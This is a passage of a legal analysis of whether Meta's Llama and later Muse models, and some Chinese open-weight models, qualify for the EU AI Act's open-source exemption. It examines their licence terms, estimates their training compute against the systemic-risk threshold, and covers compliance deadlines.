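Commentators largely accept the Commission's position on user thresholds. Slaughter and May repeats it without mentioning Llama. A table of examples in Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) lists Llama 3-8B as not exempt and OLMo 2 as partly exempt. Hugging Face, which distributes Llama, wrote the guide with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, according to Mozilla's *The EU’s AI Act at One Year* (2025).

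The guide is not legal advice, and it slightly overstates its case by citing paragraph 83 for the view that acceptable use restrictions disqualify a licence. That paragraph does not mention such restrictions. The guide correctly adds that paragraph 84 may permit proportionate restrictions for safety.

inno3 is less confident that the Act keeps out models like Llama. It considers the Act's definition minimalist and warns that it "opens the door to 'open washing'", in which companies present models as open while restricting their use, and gives LLaMA as an example. This criticism has force as far as training data is concerned, but on restrictive licences paragraph 83 answers much of it, at least for as long as the Commission's interpretation stands.

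The Commission could change that interpretation. It proposed conditions for the exemption in a spring 2025 consultation document, according to Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions*, and changed its position on several points before the final version. Orrick, which compares the two texts in *EU Commission* (2025), expects further changes as technology advances.

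The Commission had apparently not revised the guidelines by early December 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another, but these dates are probably mistakes, because the contents it describes, including the threshold of 10^23 operations, match the July 2025 text.

The Commission does not appear to have issued a statement or decision on whether Llama qualifies, and no court appears to have ruled on it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office generally prefers to discuss compliance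 with companies first and use its formal powers if that fails. If Meta and the AI Office settled the matter in such discussions, there might never be a public ruling on Llama's licence.

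## What the answer changes for Llama and for Meta's newer models

A ruling on the licence would affect only those of Meta's models trained with between about 10^23 and 10^25 operations. A model trained with fewer is usually not a general-purpose AI model, so its provider has none of the duties that the exemption would remove. The Act presumes that a model trained with more poses systemic risk, which rules out the exemption under any licence.

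### Training compute of the Llama models

Providers estimate training compute themselves. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission gives a formula for large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or part of a word):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from using about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

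Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. The same calculation with the figures in Meta's model cards gives these results for other Llama models.

| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Does the licence matter? |
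|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Probably not: too small |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No: presumed systemic risk |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes |

The Commission offers the formula only for dense models, and the two Llama 4 models are not dense. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion of them to process a given token. With the full totals, the formula would give 2.6 × 10^25 for Scout and 5.3 × 10^25 for Maverick and wrongly put both over the threshold. The Commission's more general method counts the operations a model actually performs.

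Meta also trained Maverick partly by distillation from a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which uses 288 billion parameters per token. Training Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens would have taken at least 5 × 10^25 operations. Under paragraph 122 of the Commission's guidelines, a provider does not have to count the compute used to train such a "parent" model, so Maverick stays below the threshold.

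It is less clear how much compute Meta must count for generating the Behemoth outputs that Maverick learned from. Under paragraph 120, a provider must count the compute it uses to generate private synthetic data. Running Behemoth over 22 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold on its own. Meta has said that it obtained most of these outputs while training Behemoth, so it could argue that they required no compute beyond that training. The Commission does not discuss this situation.

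The result for Llama 3.1 70B is not entirely certain either. Meta's model card reports 7 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies chip time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the provider achieved. At 40% of peak speed, this method gives almost exactly 10^25 for the 70B model. It matches the token-based estimate only if the chips averaged about a quarter of their peak speed. The token-based figure is probably closer, but confirming it would require Meta's own records.

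Meta could try to rebut the presumption that the 405B model poses systemic risk by arguing that it does not match the most advanced models, a standard the Commission says in paragraph 38 it expects to rise over time. A model from July 2024 is far behind the leading models of late 2026, so Meta would have a reasonable case, though it would have to supply the evidence. If the Commission accepted the argument, the 405B model would no longer count as a systemic-risk model, and its licence would then affect whether it qualifies for the exemption.

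### The dates

The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so the extension should cover every version from Llama 2 to Llama 4, and Meta does not yet need the exemption for any of them.

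The Commission also says that providers of these older models do not have to retrain them if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. If providers lack information about the training data, they must disclose and justify this in their copyright policy and training summary, both of which they would need even under the exemption.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act do not seem to have changed the threshold or the timetable. They did not change Article 53, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers in August 2026, when its enforcement powers were due to begin. In September, Constantin (2026) still wrote in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

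### When a downstream company becomes the provider

A developer outside the EU does not avoid the duties by keeping its model out of the Union if another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. Under paragraph 58 of the Commission's guidelines, the model then counts as placed on the EU market, and its original developer is normally the provider.

Paragraph 59 makes an exception if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion extends to products intended for the EU market. The company that brings such a product to the EU then becomes the provider of the model inside it and has to document that model, even though somebody else trained it.

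Llama's exclusion clause is narrower than that. It binds only licensees based in the EU, and Meta lets companies from elsewhere sell products containing its multimodal models in the EU. If a Californian company builds a photo-editing app on Llama 4 Scout and sells it in France, Meta remains the provider of Scout because it has permitted the sale, and the Californian company is responsible only for its app. The clause therefore counts against Meta on the right of access but does not relieve it of any duties.

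Other developers have drawn broader territorial limits. The licence for H3, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, excludes the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. MiniMax attributes the European exclusion to unsettled regulation. Whether this exclusion meets paragraph 59 would depend on whether the licence also bars others from selling products in the EU that contain H3.

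A company can also become a provider by retraining a model heavily. The Commission's rough threshold is a third of the original training compute, or about 2 × 10^24 operations for Llama 3.1 70B. Very few fine-tuning projects come near that. A company that exceeded it would have to document its changes and could not easily claim the exemption, because Meta's terms, including the user cap, would still apply to the modified model.

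### What losing the exemption costs Meta

Without the exemption, Meta must write technical documentation for the authorities and information for downstream developers. It may not have to fulfil the third duty, appointing a representative in the EU, because a provider established in Ireland does not need one. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, the proprietary model family that followed Llama, names Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the provider, as does Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its image generator, Muse Image. Meta could presumably take the same position on Llama.

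Meta can easily afford to produce the two documents. It released about 15 main models between Llama 2 and Llama 4, and its model cards already contain some of the required information, such as architecture, training time and test results. If a specialist on €15,000 a month needed two months for each model, the total would be €450,000. This estimate is crude, and older records may be hard to reconstruct, but even ten times that amount would be trivial for Meta. The cost would matter much more to a small company releasing its only model.

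Disclosure may matter more to Meta than money. Without the exemption, Meta would have to describe its training methods to the AI Office on request. The Act requires the office to keep trade secrets confidential, but the office could still use the information to question Meta's choices.

Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice adds to its burden. The code is a voluntary set of measures that providers can use to show that they comply. Under paragraph 95 of the guidelines, the Commission expects a company outside the code to report what it does instead and explain why that is sufficient, for example by comparing its measures with the code's. Such a company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta would bear some of this burden even with the exemption, because it would still have to show that it complies on copyright.

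The greater financial risk is claiming the exemption wrongly. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so it could be fined up to about $6 billion. A fine for missing documentation would probably be far smaller, but writing the documents would still cost less than challenging the Commission's interpretation in court.

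### Muse Glimmer

Meta has no extra time to bring its 2026 models into compliance, because they all reached the market after August 2025. They also come under different licences. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer. Meta trained it on data generated by its Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

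Muse Glimmer is licensed under Apache 2.0, which has no user cap, no list of forbidden uses and no exclusion of Europeans. It also lets developers choose their own names for derived models. On Hugging Face, for example, arpecious offers a model called *Optime 30B* with Meta's Muse Glimmer model card attached. The Llama licence requires the names of models derived from Llama to begin with "Llama".

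Muse Glimmer is also very likely below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. A dense model of its size would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach it. The compute used to train Muse Spark does not count towards Glimmer's total, but the compute used to generate Glimmer's private training data does. Glimmer should qualify for the exemption if its published documentation is complete and downloading it does not involve handing over personal data for commercial use.

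### Muse Spark Open

Two months later Meta released a much larger open-weight model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. This time Meta wrote a new licence, the Muse Model License, instead of using Apache 2.0. The licence has "limited commercial terms", and Meta says many developers pay nothing under it.

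Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software. But a company that sells access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Riley also reports that Meta bans military and critical infrastructure uses and requires a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label.

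The hosting clause replaces Llama's limit on users with a limit on revenue, which does not help Meta under the Commission's guidelines. Paragraph 83 rules out both user thresholds and separate commercial licences for specific use cases, and hosting is a specific use case. If Meta charges for the separate agreement, the clause also resembles the paid use "over a certain scale" that paragraph 86 treats as monetisation. It fits that description more easily than Llama's user cap did, because a revenue threshold for companies that sell the model is obviously about money.

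Under the new clause, a company with a billion users can apparently run Muse Spark Open inside its own products without asking Meta, which the Llama licence does not allow. But the Commission's test requires everyone to have the four rights, and large hosting companies do not have them.

The remaining terms raise issues familiar from Llama. The label should be acceptable because it is a form of attribution. The ban on use in critical infrastructure is as doubtful as Llama's, and a blanket military ban would also need a safety justification. *Muse Spark Open* (2026), a guide to the model by the technology blog Digital Matters, says Meta does not intend it for anyone under 18. That would be a problem only if the licence makes it a condition of use. Access on Hugging Face is gated, according to the software company Mixpeek, so what Meta does with applicants' personal data matters here too. Redistribution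 seems to work in practice, since Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a repackaged version of the weights under the same licence.

Muse Spark Open may have used too much training compute for the exemption anyway. Meta's release post does not state the number of training tokens, but Meta's training summary for the original Muse Spark reports more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio. If the open model was also trained on at least 30 trillion tokens, its estimated training compute is at least 6 × (4.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or about 7.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations. The estimate would pass the 10^25 threshold at roughly 40 trillion tokens.

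This inference is uncertain because Meta built the open model from version 1.2, not from the original, and the summary gives the size of the datasets, which may differ from the number of tokens processed in training. But "more than 10 trillion" has no upper limit, and Meta would also have to count later training and any private synthetic data, so the model could easily be over the threshold.

Some press coverage suggests that the exemption favours releasing a weaker model openly while keeping a stronger one closed. Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after launching a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "the split the EU AI Act's open-source exemption is built around".

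She is right that the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so a company gains nothing under it by opening its most powerful models. But a model can be weaker than Muse Wonder and still exceed 10^25 training operations, and publishing its weights does not make its licence free and open-source. Of Meta's two open-weight Muse releases, only Muse Glimmer fits the description. Muse Spark Open does not, because of its licence and possibly also its training compute.

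Losing the exemption should add even less work for Meta with the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 than with Llama. Meta already has to document the closed Muse models it sells access to, because they never qualified for the exemption. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so much of the documentation for Muse Spark 1.2 should also cover the open version.

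### Similar licences from Chinese developers

Meta was not the first to set a revenue threshold for hosting companies. According to Huxiu, the licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a similar clause that requires hosts to get a separate agreement if they and their affiliates have had more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months. Because the threshold is based on total revenue, a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before it has earned anything from K3, while a start-up with $19 million doesn't need one even if all its revenue comes from hosting models.

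The licence for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has a higher threshold of $50 million, but its clause also covers coding and office assistants that compete with Alibaba's own products. Both licences would fail paragraph 83 for the same reason as Meta's. Like Meta, Alibaba keeps a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, under Apache 2.0.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, earns money from a hosted service, which does not depend on the licence. In August 2026 it released new weights for V4-Pro under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no revenue threshold. On the same day, it announced a 350% increase in the service's peak price for output. Paragraph 88 of the Commission's guidelines allows such optional paid services, as long as the model itself remains free to use.
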